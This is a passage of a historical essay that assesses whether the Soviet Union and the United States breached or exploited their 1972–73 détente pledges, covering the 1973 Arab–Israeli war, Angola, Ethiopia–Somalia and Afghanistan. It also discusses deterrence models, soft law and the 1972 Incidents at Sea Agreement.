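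This complaint usually combines three charges. A breach is conduct that contradicts a particular clause, so testing for one means comparing the text with what the government did. Disregard means that Soviet leaders acted as if they had never signed, so the evidence is how they reached their decisions. Exploitation means that Moscow gained something because Washington relied on the accords, for instance, if Washington ignored signs of war because Brezhnev had promised restraint. Breach and exploitation could each have occurred without the other.

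### Did Moscow break a clause?

The charge that Moscow failed to give warning of the war depends on what Soviet leaders knew before the attack. Naumkin and Kuznetsov (2023), in *The 1973 October War and the Soviet Union*, write that Moscow formally learned of the war only after it had begun. But Sadat's warning to the Soviet ambassador on 3 October probably gave Moscow at least two days' notice that war was coming, though not the hour.

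The consultation clause, which looks like the obvious one to cite, applies only to a risk of "nuclear conflict" or "nuclear war" (United Nations, 1974). Nobody in Washington saw such a risk on 4 October, when American intelligence did not expect a war of any kind. Soviet leaders expected the Arabs to lose a conventional war, so they could have argued that they did not yet have a duty to consult.

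Kissinger relied on a broader obligation when he answered a reporter on 12 October. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Press Conference by US Secretary of State Dr. Henry Kissinger* (1973), he said that if either government had "certain knowledge of imminent military operations" in an explosive region, the signed principles "required" that both have an opportunity to calm the situation. He named no clause, but the third of the Basic Principles fits best. In it, the two governments promised to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would increase tension, and it was certainly in Brezhnev's power to send Nixon a private message.

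Kissinger made much of the Soviet case himself in the same answer, when he conceded that passing on such information would have been "a heavy responsibility". Brezhnev had also given a general warning in June. Quandt (2023), who followed the war from the White House staff, writes that Brezhnev had "ineffectually tried to warn against the war". A specific warning would not necessarily have prevented the war, since it might have led Israel to strike first. There is still a fair case that Moscow's silence breached the third principle, because "everything in their power" is a demanding standard, but almost no case that it breached the consultation clause.

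The Soviet resupply of the Arab armies bears on the pledge of restraint and the sentence on unilateral advantage. Moscow was flying in weapons, partly to gain prestige, while it was asking for a ceasefire, and the weapons helped its clients keep fighting. Soviet arms had also made the attack possible. In March 1974 Kissinger told editors of the *Washington Post* that Moscow had not provoked the war but had provided "the objective conditions in which the war could happen", according to the Office of the Historian's record.

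But neither accord mentions arms supplies, and both exempt existing obligations. The Soviet Union had a friendship treaty with Egypt, signed in May 1971, that provided for military cooperation. It had no such treaty with Syria, but the 1973 agreement also protects obligations in "other appropriate documents" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1973), and an arms contract might qualify.

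Before the war, Moscow had also repeatedly refused Sadat the advanced weapons he wanted, as Janice Gross Stein points out in *Book Review Roundtable*. The roundtable, introduced by Salim Yaqub, debates *A Lost Peace* (2023), the political scientist Galen Jackson's history of superpower diplomacy over the Arab–Israeli dispute. Jackson thinks these refusals were the main reason Sadat expelled more than 10,000 Soviet military personnel in July 1972.

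Naumkin and Kuznetsov find it puzzling that Moscow went on supplying an ally that had told it so little. Radchenko, drawing on Soviet archives, argues in Yaqub's roundtable that Brezhnev mainly feared the damage to Soviet prestige if an American client thrashed a Soviet one. Brezhnev had once told the Egyptians that if they began a fight, they had to win it. On this account the airlift was meant to avert a loss, and the case for a breach is weak because the Basic Principles do not specify whether averting a loss counts as seeking an advantage.

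Moscow's appeals to other Arab states are harder to defend. Under the third principle it was supposed to be preventing conflicts, but Brezhnev sent his message to Algeria and a Soviet diplomat reportedly lobbied Jordan's king. The word "indirectly" in the second principle also seems to cover gains that Moscow might have made through other countries' armies.

The Soviet defence was that the Arabs were in the right. Primakov, in *The fourth Arab-Israeli war*, an article for an international communist journal, says that Israel had "unleashed" the earlier wars and accuses it of deliberate brutality in its air raids. If so, encouraging other Arabs to help was solidarity with a victim. This defence depends on the Soviet view, which Washington had not accepted, that peaceful coexistence never ruled out such support. A more practical defence is that the message may have changed very little. Iraqi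 troops were already attacking in Syria by 12 October, and Arab governments had many reasons of their own to join the war.

Brezhnev threatened in a letter to intervene. In their reply of 25 October, the Americans cited both the Basic Principles and Article II of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. Article II covers threats of force as well as its use, and it protects "other countries", which would include Israel. In memoirs quoted in the official edition of Brezhnev's letter, Kissinger ranks the threat among the most serious challenges a Soviet leader ever made to an American president.

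Brezhnev could reply that Egypt had invited the troops, that he had proposed a joint force first, and that its purpose was to enforce a ceasefire both governments had sponsored. The 1973 agreement also left the UN Charter unaffected, but the Charter gave him little help if he acted alone, because the Security Council had not authorised anyone to use force. Dobrynin seems to have seen this difficulty. On 25 October he advised Moscow to say that it would send troops only as part of a UN force under a Security Council decision, and that such a force was no threat to the United States.

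Of the four acts, Brezhnev's threat is the strongest case for a breach of the 1973 agreement, because Article II covers threats, though he threatened only to consider acting.

### Did Soviet leaders simply ignore the accords?

The Soviets ignored some parts of the accords much more than others. Their handling of the airlift and the appeal to Algeria suggests that they gave the pledge of restraint little thought once a client state was fighting. On 25 October Dobrynin did propose invoking a clause, but largely to win a propaganda argument.

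Soviet leaders took the danger of a superpower war far more seriously than their promises about regional rivalry. They pressed Egypt and Syria to stop, invited Kissinger to Moscow, and ignored the American alert. After the war, according to Galen Jackson's reply in the roundtable, Brezhnev said that the Arabs could "go to hell" and that Moscow would not start a world war because of them. "Disregard" is therefore a reasonable description of how Moscow treated those regional promises, but a poor one of how it treated the promise to avoid nuclear war. Arbatov's reading of peaceful coexistence would have led Americans to expect roughly this.

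### The case against Washington

Each of the main complaints about Soviet conduct has an American counterpart. The United States armed Israel on a large scale. Drawing on Jackson's book, Maia Carter Hallward, another reviewer in the roundtable, writes that it also urged the Israeli army to advance on Damascus. That is at least as hard to reconcile with restraint as the Soviet message to Algeria.

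Kissinger's conduct in Israel on 22 October is hard to reconcile with the standard he had set ten days earlier. He told Meir that Washington would not protest violently if Israeli forces advanced overnight. He was not certain that Israel would break the ceasefire, but he knew enough to give both sides "an opportunity to calm the situation", and he did not tell Moscow.

Of all the acts in the war, the consultation clause applied most clearly to the US alert. American officials could call the alert a precaution, but if either country broke the clause in October 1973, it was more plausibly the United States than the Soviet Union, because Moscow's main omission came before there was any visible nuclear risk.

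The evidence that Washington sought unilateral advantage is unusually direct. In August 1974, Kissinger told the new president, Gerald Ford, that the aim before the war had been to create "such frustrations" that the Arabs would leave the Soviet Union and turn to the United States, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). Part of that period came after May 1972, when Nixon signed the Basic Principles, which said that efforts to gain at the other side's expense were inconsistent with their objectives. Kissinger had described the wartime strategy to the Cabinet in similar terms in March 1974, saying that the Arabs had to see that Moscow "could give them only arms", whereas Washington could give them a settlement, according to the library's record of the meeting.

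He kept to this policy after the ceasefire. In December 1973 the two governments co-sponsored a peace conference in Geneva, which met briefly and never reconvened. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which Yaqub quotes, that Soviet cooperation was necessary to convene the conference, and that Washington would afterwards try to reduce the Soviet role "to a minimum". The Richard Nixon Foundation still presents Sadat's shift of alignment from Moscow to Washington as possibly the most positive outcome of the war.

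This can also be defended. Sadat wanted to change sides, and nothing in the accords obliged an American government to turn him away. Stein adds that getting Soviet forces out of Egypt greatly reduced the risk of a war between the superpowers, and reducing that risk was the main purpose of the 1973 agreement. The argument about consequences is a good one, but it does little to answer the charge of seeking unilateral advantage, because a gain can make the world safer and still come at a rival's expense.

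### Did the accords lower the American guard?

Strictly speaking, the Soviet Union exploited the accords only if the United States relied on them and the Soviet Union gained from that reliance. The surprise attack is the natural place to look for both.

The American mistake about Egypt predated the 1973 agreement. In early May 1973, National Security Council staff noticed that Arab states were moving missiles and bombers and appeared to be "preparing for war". In a report that Burr reproduces, the staff concluded that these moves gave the Arabs no "rational basis" for an early attack and might be meant to put pressure on Israel and Washington. At the end of that month, three weeks before Nixon signed the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, the State Department analyst Roger Merick put the chance of major fighting between Egypt and Israel within six months at better than even. His warning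 was accurate, but it did not prevail within the government.

American officials later gave several explanations for failing to foresee the war, and none was that they had trusted Moscow. Kissinger told reporters on 12 October that American and Israeli intelligence had said there was practically no danger each of the three times they were asked in the week before the war. He said they had the facts right, but Egypt had held manoeuvres every September for ten years, and people fit facts to what they expect. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, thought the Americans had been "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". Kissinger told Ford that he had operated since 1967 on the "historical illusion" that the Arabs were militarily impotent.

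A weaker charge is harder to rule out. American officials might have taken Moscow's silence as reassurance because they assumed that a partner in détente would tell them about a coming war. Kissinger's statement that the principles "required" a warning suggests that he thought he was entitled to one, but he made it after the attack, when he had a reason to complain. When Quandt tried to explain the Soviet evacuation on the morning of 6 October, he did not treat the accords as a reason to discount the danger.

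Also, Sadat decided on the war without telling Moscow, so it is difficult to see how Moscow could have planned to use the war to exploit American trust.

Critics of détente had a better argument about what happened once the fighting started. *The New Republic*'s *Russian Roulette* observed that Kissinger "seemed to bend over backward to minimize Soviet involvement in the war", partly because he was worried about critics in the Senate. If he tolerated the Soviet airlift to protect détente, Moscow gained some time from American attachment to the accords. The record gives this limited support, because concern for détente affected what Kissinger said publicly more than the aid the United States sent. On the day he described the Soviet airlift mildly in public, he told Defence Secretary James Schlesinger that Israel was "near disaster" because of "massive sabotage" by the Pentagon. Nixon ordered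 the full American airlift the next day.

Kissinger blamed Watergate, not the accords, for Brezhnev's threat on 24 October. That night he told Haig that the Soviets had found "a cripple facing impeachment", meaning Nixon. He was probably wrong that Moscow was exploiting Watergate.

Moscow also gained little from the war. Kissinger told Ford that the Soviets had "lost Egypt" after committing enormous prestige, and were in trouble in Syria. Moscow could have tried to exploit the accords and failed, but there is little sign that it tried.

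The events of 21–23 October come closer to the strict definition, but with the United States as the exploiter. Brezhnev agreed a ceasefire with Kissinger and expected the United States to hold Israel to it. Israel then surrounded an Egyptian army, with some encouragement from Kissinger, and the siege gave Washington valuable influence over Sadat. In the roundtable, Jackson quotes Kissinger as saying that the Soviets took détente "seriously" while "we're using it tactically". The fit is imperfect because Brezhnev relied on a specific ceasefire, not on the general pledges of 1972 and 1973. But he did lose something by trusting an American promise, and it is hard to find an American loss in this war that came from trusting a Soviet one.

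### What Kissinger said about Soviet conduct

Kissinger's judgements varied somewhat with his audience. On 8 October he warned that détente could not survive irresponsibility, including in the Middle East. Four days later he said that the message to Algeria and the airlift were not "helpful" but did not amount to irresponsibility. He called the airlift "moderate" and, moments later, "fairly substantial". He also said that Soviet behaviour had been less provocative than in the 1967 war. He had good reason to be polite, because he was still hoping for Soviet help with a ceasefire.

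He was often more generous to Moscow in private. According to Jackson, he called the idea that Moscow had urged the Arabs to attack "absolutely preposterous", and remarked that the Soviets had not retaliated much even though American strategy had put them in "an awful bind". In March 1974 he told the *Washington Post*'s editors that Moscow had not shown the restraint it could have, but that its conduct was understandable if it expected the Arabs to lose and wanted to keep its influence. According to the Ford Presidential Library's record, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that month that a Politburo member could make a much stronger case against détente than an American could, and that the Soviet Union "must be beside itself" over the Middle East.

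By August Kissinger judged that the Soviets had opposed the war but "didn't try to stop it", and that they had supported the Arabs, "but not enough". The second judgment falls well short of accusing them of aggression. When Ford asked whether the war hadn't been helpful, Kissinger replied that "we couldn't have done better if we had set the scenario".

Kissinger had a purpose in all these private remarks too, since he was defending his own policy and liked to present himself as having outmanoeuvred Moscow. But he told hostile, friendly and official audiences that the Soviet Union had not started the war. Nixon was also unwilling to give up on the relationship. In *Memorandum for the President's File by Secretary of State Kissinger* (1973), Kissinger records Nixon saying that it had "helped enormously in the present crisis".

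### How historians and critics have judged it

Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied how the superpowers tried to prevent crises, treated the war as the first test of the accords. He took seriously the Soviet failure to give a clearer warning, but recognised that giving one would have meant betraying Moscow's allies. He thought the two governments should have met afterwards to work out what their promises required in a case like this, but they did not.

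George was mainly interested in why the arrangements for preventing a crisis failed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who wrote a long history of détente, focused more on the United States and whether Americans were applying the same rules to both sides. He argued that each government excused in itself what it condemned in the other, and that Washington had worked to reduce Soviet influence while complaining of Soviet opportunism.

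Richard Ned Lebow and Stein, who interviewed former officials from both countries for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), were more critical of both governments. They argued that each wanted to avoid a confrontation while making gains through its client, and that neither saw how badly these aims conflicted. They thought the American alert had deterred nothing, because Soviet leaders had no plan to send troops. This makes Brezhnev's letter look more like a bluff than preparation for an invasion, although a bluff can still be a threat under Article II.

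American critics of détente reached a harsher conclusion about Moscow. Senator Henry Jackson, the best known of them, objected when Kissinger called the airlift moderate, as the National Security Archive's *New Kissinger Telcons Shed Light on U.S. Policy during the War* notes. *The New Republic* wondered whether Moscow's devotion to the new structure of peace was "more rhetorical than real". The critics were right that Soviet leaders had let their clients' war take priority over a promise of restraint. They were much less convincing when they treated this as unique to Moscow or as proof that the accords had left the United States exposed.

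Galen Jackson's *Who Killed Détente?* (2020) goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that the United States, not the Soviet Union, refused to cooperate on an Arab–Israeli settlement. His evidence includes Gromyko's September 1971 offer to Nixon to withdraw Soviet troops from the region as part of a settlement. Radchenko replies that Moscow wanted a peace that would strengthen its own position, and that it was unreasonable to expect Kissinger to approach a cold war without a Cold War mentality. Yaqub points out that Radchenko's Middle Eastern examples all date from 1967 to 1972, while much of Jackson's best evidence is later. The two accounts are closer than they first appear, since Soviet leaders could easily have wanted both a settlement and more influence.

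### What is still in dispute

The documents leave little doubt that Sadat chose the war, that Moscow knew something of it beforehand and said nothing, and that Kissinger was trying to drive the Soviet Union out of Egypt. On this evidence, misjudgement of Arab strength explains the American surprise far better than trust in Soviet promises does.

It is unclear how far Brezhnev would have gone if Israel had destroyed Egypt's Third Army. Former Soviet officials say he did not intend to fight, but Kissinger told Ford that if Israel won the next war too heavily, Soviet intervention would be "almost inevitable". Historians also disagree about whether a Soviet warning on 4 October would have stopped the war or only started it sooner, and about what settlement terms Moscow would have accepted. Some of the best evidence on those terms is in Moscow. Radchenko studied part of it before Russia invaded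 Ukraine, and now advises other researchers not to go there.

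## Did the pledges restrain either side after 1973?

Nixon and Brezhnev endorsed both accords again after the October 1973 war, at their last summit in the summer of 1974. The United Nations' *Joint US-Soviet Communique* (1974) records that they noted the "fundamental importance" of the two texts and said they wanted to make the improvement in relations "irreversible". Its passage on the Middle East does not mention the nuclear alert of the previous October, or what the accords had required of either government during the war. President Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok that November and reaffirmed the "fundamental joint decisions" of the earlier summits, according to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*.

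Between 1975 and 1979, the superpowers backed opposite sides in Angola's civil war and quarrelled over a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Soviet leaders already believed, before the war in Angola became serious, that the United States was not keeping its side of the bargain.

### Soviet grievances

In the 1974 communiqué, Nixon and Brezhnev also promised to bring a 1972 trade agreement into force as soon as possible. It would have given Soviet goods the same American tariffs as most other countries' goods. Congress then passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and withheld normal tariffs from communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main purpose was to help Soviet Jews leave. The Soviet Union rejected the emigration condition and abandoned the trade agreement that month.

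Soviet leaders could make a decent case from the Basic Principles, in which the two governments had agreed to promote trade actively and to base their relations on non-interference in internal affairs. But Congress had never voted on the Basic Principles and saw no reason to let them limit its power over tariffs.

The other grievance was the Middle East. Nixon and Brezhnev had promised in 1974 to coordinate their efforts there, but Kissinger continued to exclude Moscow. Carter briefly tried a joint approach and issued a statement with the Soviet Union in October 1977. Sadat flew to Jerusalem the next month, and Egypt and Israel then negotiated through Washington. According to the State Department, Brezhnev complained to Carter in September 1978, calling the joint statement a good "asset". In June 1979 Carter told Brezhnev that the United States had tried to bring everyone to Geneva but that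 Syria and others had refused.

The Moscow Times' *To a Historian, the Breakdown of U.S.-Russian Relations Looks Eerily Familiar* (2024) explains that Brezhnev had made better relations with Washington a personal priority because he wanted to be recognized as an equal. Exclusion from the Middle East was therefore a humiliation as well as a diplomatic setback. These grievances do not excuse what Moscow did in Africa and Afghanistan, but they left it with less to lose by annoying Washington.

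### Angola, 1975–76

Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and its new rulers agreed that Angola would become independent in November 1975. Three armed movements fought to govern it. The Soviet Union backed the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA), while the United States, Zaire and South Africa helped its rivals. By late January 1976 the MPLA was winning, and Kissinger said the Soviet Union had sent nearly $200 million of arms and Cuba about 11,000 soldiers.

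Kissinger invoked the Basic Principles without naming them. At a news conference on 14 January, he said that the Soviet move ran counter to the principle of avoiding unilateral advantage, "which we have jointly enunciated" (U.S. Department of State, *The Department of State Bulletin*, 1976). He added that Russia had never had a historic interest in that part of the world. The second principle does not require a legitimate interest to be historic, so Kissinger was again filling a gap with his own interpretation.

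Kissinger attached no penalty to the charge. He was about to fly to Moscow for talks on limiting strategic arms, and he confirmed to a reporter that the talks would not suffer even if the Soviets had failed to pull back from Angola by the end of his trip. This was sensible, because without a new agreement Moscow would be free to build more missile submarines without dismantling older missiles. But it left him with little to threaten. According to a transcript at the Ford Presidential Library, a reporter asked him what it meant to call Soviet actions incompatible with détente: "What is the 'or else'?" Kissinger began by distinguishing the parts of the relationship that came with being superpowers from those that Washington could adjust in response to Soviet behaviour. Washington had little left to adjust, since Congress had already ruled out trade and credit as levers, as he told a Senate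 subcommittee on 29 January, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Involvement in Civil War in Angola* (1976).

Kissinger's evidence suggests that Moscow paid more attention to the military balance than to the principles. On 9 December 1975 Ford proposed to the Soviet ambassador that all outside powers stop intervening in Angola. The Soviet airlift paused that day and resumed on 24 December, shortly after the Senate voted to block further American aid to the MPLA's rivals. Kissinger argued that the vote had removed Moscow's reason for caution. The timing fits his argument, but he was defending a covert programme that Congress had just stopped, and the airlift might have paused for another reason.

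The case for a Soviet breach was also less clear than Kissinger made it sound. The subcommittee's chairman, Dick Clark, cited reports that a White House committee had authorised $300,000 for one of the MPLA's rivals in January 1975, two months before the large Soviet arms shipments. He compared the question of who had started it to the chicken and the egg. South African forces had also entered the war against the MPLA, though Kissinger denied any collusion with them. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who used Cuban archives for *Conflicting Missions* (2002), found that Fidel Castro decided to send combat troops without asking Moscow first. Soviet weapons made the Cuban expedition much more effective, but Kissinger was probably wrong to treat the troops as a Soviet instrument.

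### Ethiopia and Somalia, 1977–78

Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a largely Somali region of Ethiopia, in July 1977. The Soviet Union had armed Somalia for years, but it was also courting Ethiopia's new revolutionary government and switched its support to Ethiopia. It flew in large quantities of weapons and supported more than 10,000 Cuban troops, who helped drive the Somali army out by March 1978.

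Soviet officials could defend this fairly easily, since they were helping a recognised government expel an invader. The Americans objected to the scale of the operation and to the lasting influence Moscow might gain from it. Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 21 December 1977 that he hoped their countries could keep African disputes from becoming major international conflicts. On 14 February his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, asked Dobrynin for the prompt withdrawal of all foreign troops from Ethiopia and Somalia. The summaries of these exchanges in the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980* mention neither accord.

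Vance also made a narrower demand for a firm commitment that the Ethiopians and Cubans would not cross into Somalia. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, favoured sending an aircraft carrier to reinforce this demand, but Vance and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, opposed sending one. According to the Cuban ambassador to Ethiopia, an American envoy dropped the demand for the immediate removal of Soviet and Cuban advisers after Ethiopia's leader promised neutrality. On 16 March Vance told Dobrynin he was satisfied that the Ethiopians had not crossed the border.

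It is hard to know how much difference the demand made, because Ethiopia had recovered its territory and Moscow had little reason to want a war inside Somalia. But everyone knew where the border was and could see whether an army had crossed it, while there was no comparable agreement on what "restraint" meant.

The broader American complaint achieved nothing. According to the Wilson Center's summary of Politburo minutes from 27 April 1978, Brezhnev said he had given Vance a "strong rebuff" over Africa. At a later conference of former officials, a Soviet participant recalled Moscow insisting that its support for liberation movements had nothing to do with détente, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. Brzezinski thought the two were linked, and later wrote that the arms talks lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

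### Afghanistan, 1979

Carter and Brezhnev signed a strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In the *Vienna Summit Meeting Joint U.S.-U.S.S.R. Communiqué* (The American Presidency Project, 1979), they reaffirmed their conviction that "full implementation" of every provision of the Basic Principles would make relations more stable.

They also tried to add some of the procedures that the earlier accords lacked. The Office of the Historian's *Joint Declaration*, a secret document that both leaders apparently signed, provided for summits, in principle every year, and at least two meetings a year between the foreign ministers. Either government could also call a meeting of senior representatives or experts about an emerging regional conflict. Officials might have used such a meeting to discuss Afghanistan before Soviet troops went in, but the declaration did not oblige them to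 consult.

By December 1979, the Afghan communists who had seized power in April 1978 were losing control of the country. Late that month Soviet troops invaded, killed the president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed a replacement. On 28 December Carter protested over the hotline, calling the invasion "a clear violation of the Basic Principles" and complaining that Moscow had not discussed it with him beforehand (text reproduced as Carter, 1979, *Carter protests Soviet invasion of Afghanistan*).

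Carter added that both countries had promised "to consult when threats to the peace arise". He did not name the 1973 agreement, whose consultation clause was narrower and applied only when a nuclear war seemed possible. His appeal to the third of the Basic Principles, on preventing conflicts, was better supported.

Brezhnev replied the next day in a letter included in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). He said that the Afghan government had repeatedly asked for troops, most recently on 26 December. He called the matter exclusively the business of the two countries and cited the right of collective self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. He did not answer the charge about the Basic Principles. Their twelfth principle would have been little use to him, because it exempted only obligations "earlier assumed" and the Soviet–Afghan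 friendship treaty dated from 1978. He closed by professing loyalty to the "spirit" of the agreements between Moscow and Washington.

This defence was obviously weak, because Soviet troops had just killed the head of the government that had supposedly invited them. Carter made this point in his letter, but it did not affect Soviet policy. UPI (1979) reported that the airlift was continuing, at a reduced rate, when Brezhnev's answer arrived. In a letter of 1 February (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1980), Moscow still claimed to "adamantly adhere" to peaceful coexistence.

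Carter then punished the Soviet Union by halting grain sales and postponing the ratification of SALT II, as Time's *My Opinion of the Russians Has Changed Most Drastically* reported, and by leading a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan more than nine years after the invasion.

### How the pledges became accusations

The pledges of restraint gave Americans a standard for criticizing Moscow, and they soon used it to criticize one another too. After Kissinger publicly said that the Soviet Union was violating a joint principle in Angola, Americans could fairly ask why he was going to Moscow. He complained on 14 January that messages to Moscow lost credibility when they lacked support at home, but his own refusal to link Angola to the arms talks must also have weakened them.

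Ronald Reagan was then challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking détente as a series of one-sided concessions. In March 1976 Ford stopped using the word "détente". Raymond Garthoff, quoted by the National Security Archive, judged 1976 a turning point because the White House decided to "shelve" the policy until after the election.

Carter criticised Ford on similar grounds. According to Brzezinski's memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, Carter supported détente but criticised the previous administration for letting the Soviet Union exploit it. His campaign speeches called for a more reciprocal détente. This committed him to getting better Soviet behaviour than Ford had, but did not make clear how he would get it.

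In June 1978 Carter told an audience at the US Naval Academy that Moscow could choose either confrontation or cooperation. The next day Brezhnev told the Politburo that Carter seemed to be seeking re-election "under the banner of anti-Soviet policy". Brezhnev may have exaggerated the electoral motive, but he had some reason to discount accusations made during American political contests. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter said that he had drastically changed his opinion of the Russians. Reagan, who defeated him in 1980, could treat this as an admission of naivety.

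### Benefits that lasted

The pledges did give both governments an agreed vocabulary, which negotiators reused in the arms-talks principles of June 1973 and in the 1974 communiqué. This saved some drafting and let leaders show that they still valued the relationship. But repeating the terms did not make them more precise, and the two governments did not state in any of these texts what had counted as a breach so far.

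Each side could also cite the Basic Principles when protesting the other's conduct, and Moscow did so too. In November 1978, when the Shah of Iran was losing power, Brezhnev wrote to Carter about reports that the United States might intervene. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* quotes the third principle, on preventing conflicts and outside interference, and asks that both governments state clearly that they would stay out. Brezhnev also warned that intervention in a country on the Soviet border would affect Soviet security. The warning probably mattered more, but the principle let him raise the subject as a question about an existing promise.

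American officials found the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement less useful for this purpose. The *Index* to the Office of the Historian's volume on relations with Moscow under Carter lists eight documents for the Basic Principles and two for the 1973 agreement. This is a crude measure, but the difference makes sense because most of the disputes in those years were over interventions that seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war.

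The idea behind the consultation clause has nevertheless outlived the Soviet Union. *Loosening the Nuclear Knot* (Kimball 2022), an article in *Arms Control Today*, quoted the clause during Russia's war in Ukraine and suggested that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France consider updating and implementing the agreement together. The clause still needs implementing because Washington and Moscow never agreed on how to use it.

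### When a pledge restrains

A simple calculation helps to explain this record. Suppose a government is considering an act that may break a pledge. Let *g* be what it expects to gain, *c* the cost it will pay if others judge it to be in breach, and *p* the probability that they will. The pledge restrains the government when the expected cost is greater than the gain:

*p × c > g*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from a breach and face a penalty of 30 if others recognised it. If the rule is clear, others might recognise the breach with probability 0.6. The expected penalty is then 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than the gain, so the government holds back. If the rule is vague and the probability is only 0.2, the expected penalty is 6 and the government goes ahead. The vague rule would restrain it only if the penalty were greater than 50.

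Angola fits the vague case quite well, because several outside powers had intervened and African governments could not agree on whom to blame. At their summit in January 1976, by Kissinger's account, 22 wanted to recognise the MPLA and condemn South Africa, while another 22 wanted all foreign forces to leave. The Soviet Union also risked little, because Congress had blocked aid to the MPLA's rivals and Kissinger had kept the dispute from disrupting the arms talks.

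Afghanistan is different because the breach was easy to recognise. In January 1980 the UN General Assembly voted by 104 to 18 for the withdrawal of foreign troops. Clearer pledges would not have helped much, since Soviet leaders were afraid of losing a communist government on their own border. They also had less to lose. The trade agreement had collapsed, SALT II was in trouble in the Senate, and on 12 December, the day an inner group of the Politburo approved the intervention, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, had said on 4 December that Moscow had apparently concluded that the advantages of more direct intervention outweighed the "inevitable price" in foreign reactions.

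The model leaves out a good deal. *c* should include only the extra penalty that results from having made a promise. Carter would probably have punished the invasion of Afghanistan even without the Basic Principles, in which case they added little to the deterrent. Punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. American farmers lost sales when Carter embargoed grain, and suspending arms control would have freed Moscow from limits that Washington wanted. A rival that expects the other government to avoid this harm will lower its estimate of *c*.

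Governments don't know these quantities either. They guess them, sometimes badly, and a few frightened leaders may overrule officials who guess better. The Soviet military leadership strongly opposed the intervention in Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive. The model also treats each superpower as fully in control of what happens, which poorly describes Castro's decision on Angola. And it ignores the possibility that a pledge changes what officials want to do. If that happened in Washington or Moscow, it would be very hard to detect, because officials would never propose the otherwise tempting act at a meeting.

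### Cheap talk, audience costs and soft law

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such messages can still convey information if the sender's and receiver's interests overlap. The closer their interests, the more precise the message can be. If their interests conflict too much, the receiver does best to ignore the message. The two superpowers both wanted to avoid a nuclear war between them, so their statements about avoiding one conveyed some information. Their interests in who governed Angola were nearly opposed, so a promise of restraint there conveyed very little.

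A leader has more reason to keep to a public statement if his own country will punish him for abandoning it. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called these penalties audience costs and argued that they make threats more credible, especially from democracies. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found little evidence of this mechanism in actual crises, partly because leaders prefer ambiguous statements that leave them room to retreat.

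Both arguments concern threats more than promises of restraint, but they suggest that the American leaders who had endorsed the 1970s pledges bore part of the political damage from Soviet conduct. Brezhnev had no electorate to punish him for breaking a pledge, while American voters could punish Ford and Carter for having trusted him. This gave the two presidents a reason to accuse Moscow loudly, but it gave Moscow little reason to behave differently.

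Research on "soft law", meaning commitments weaker than ordinary binding law, offers a more favourable view. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) compares agreements by how strongly they bind, how precise they are, and how far they let a third party interpret them. It argues that a soft agreement can be a sensible start when governments are uncertain or a long negotiation is impractical, because they can make it firmer as they learn. On this view the Basic Principles were a reasonable beginning, but the two governments kept reaffirming them without making them more precise or giving anyone the job of interpreting them.

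Alexander George came to a similar conclusion from the history. He thought general norms could not prevent crises unless the superpowers also agreed on what restraint meant in particular countries. They would have to discuss how much each cared about the country and what outside help was tolerable. Vance's demand over the Somali border was a small and late example of this. George's approach is hard to apply because governments seldom know which country will matter next. In early 1974 hardly anyone in Washington would have named Angola. Negotiating over a country without its government's knowledge may also be embarrassing, and the eleventh principle, which disclaimed special rights, would have made this harder to defend.

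### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Another agreement from the 1972 Moscow summit worked much better. During the Cold War, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another at close range and sometimes collided. A history described in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) lists some 250 hostile encounters involving the two countries' forces or Soviet clients. Leaders in both capitals came to fear that such an encounter might start a war. In late 1970 Moscow agreed to talks, which the navies held in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May, four days before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles.

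The Incidents at Sea agreement tells commanders what to do. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* lists procedures for close encounters and a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. A captain knows whether his guns are pointing at another ship, and the other crew can photograph them. Like the Basic Principles, the agreement has no court or fixed penalties. If a Soviet ship broke a rule, the US Navy could complain through a naval attaché, and the two navies would discuss it at a yearly meeting.

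The number and severity of incidents fell sharply after 1972, according to an Air University review, reprinted by Khabarhub, of David Winkler's history of the agreement. Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual reviews essential to the agreement's survival. They kept complaints among naval officers, who shared professional standards and had less reason than diplomats to link a near-collision to unrelated disputes such as Angola. The two sides also made these rules more complete as they used them. Their early discussions led to a 1973 protocol that extended protection to non-military ships.

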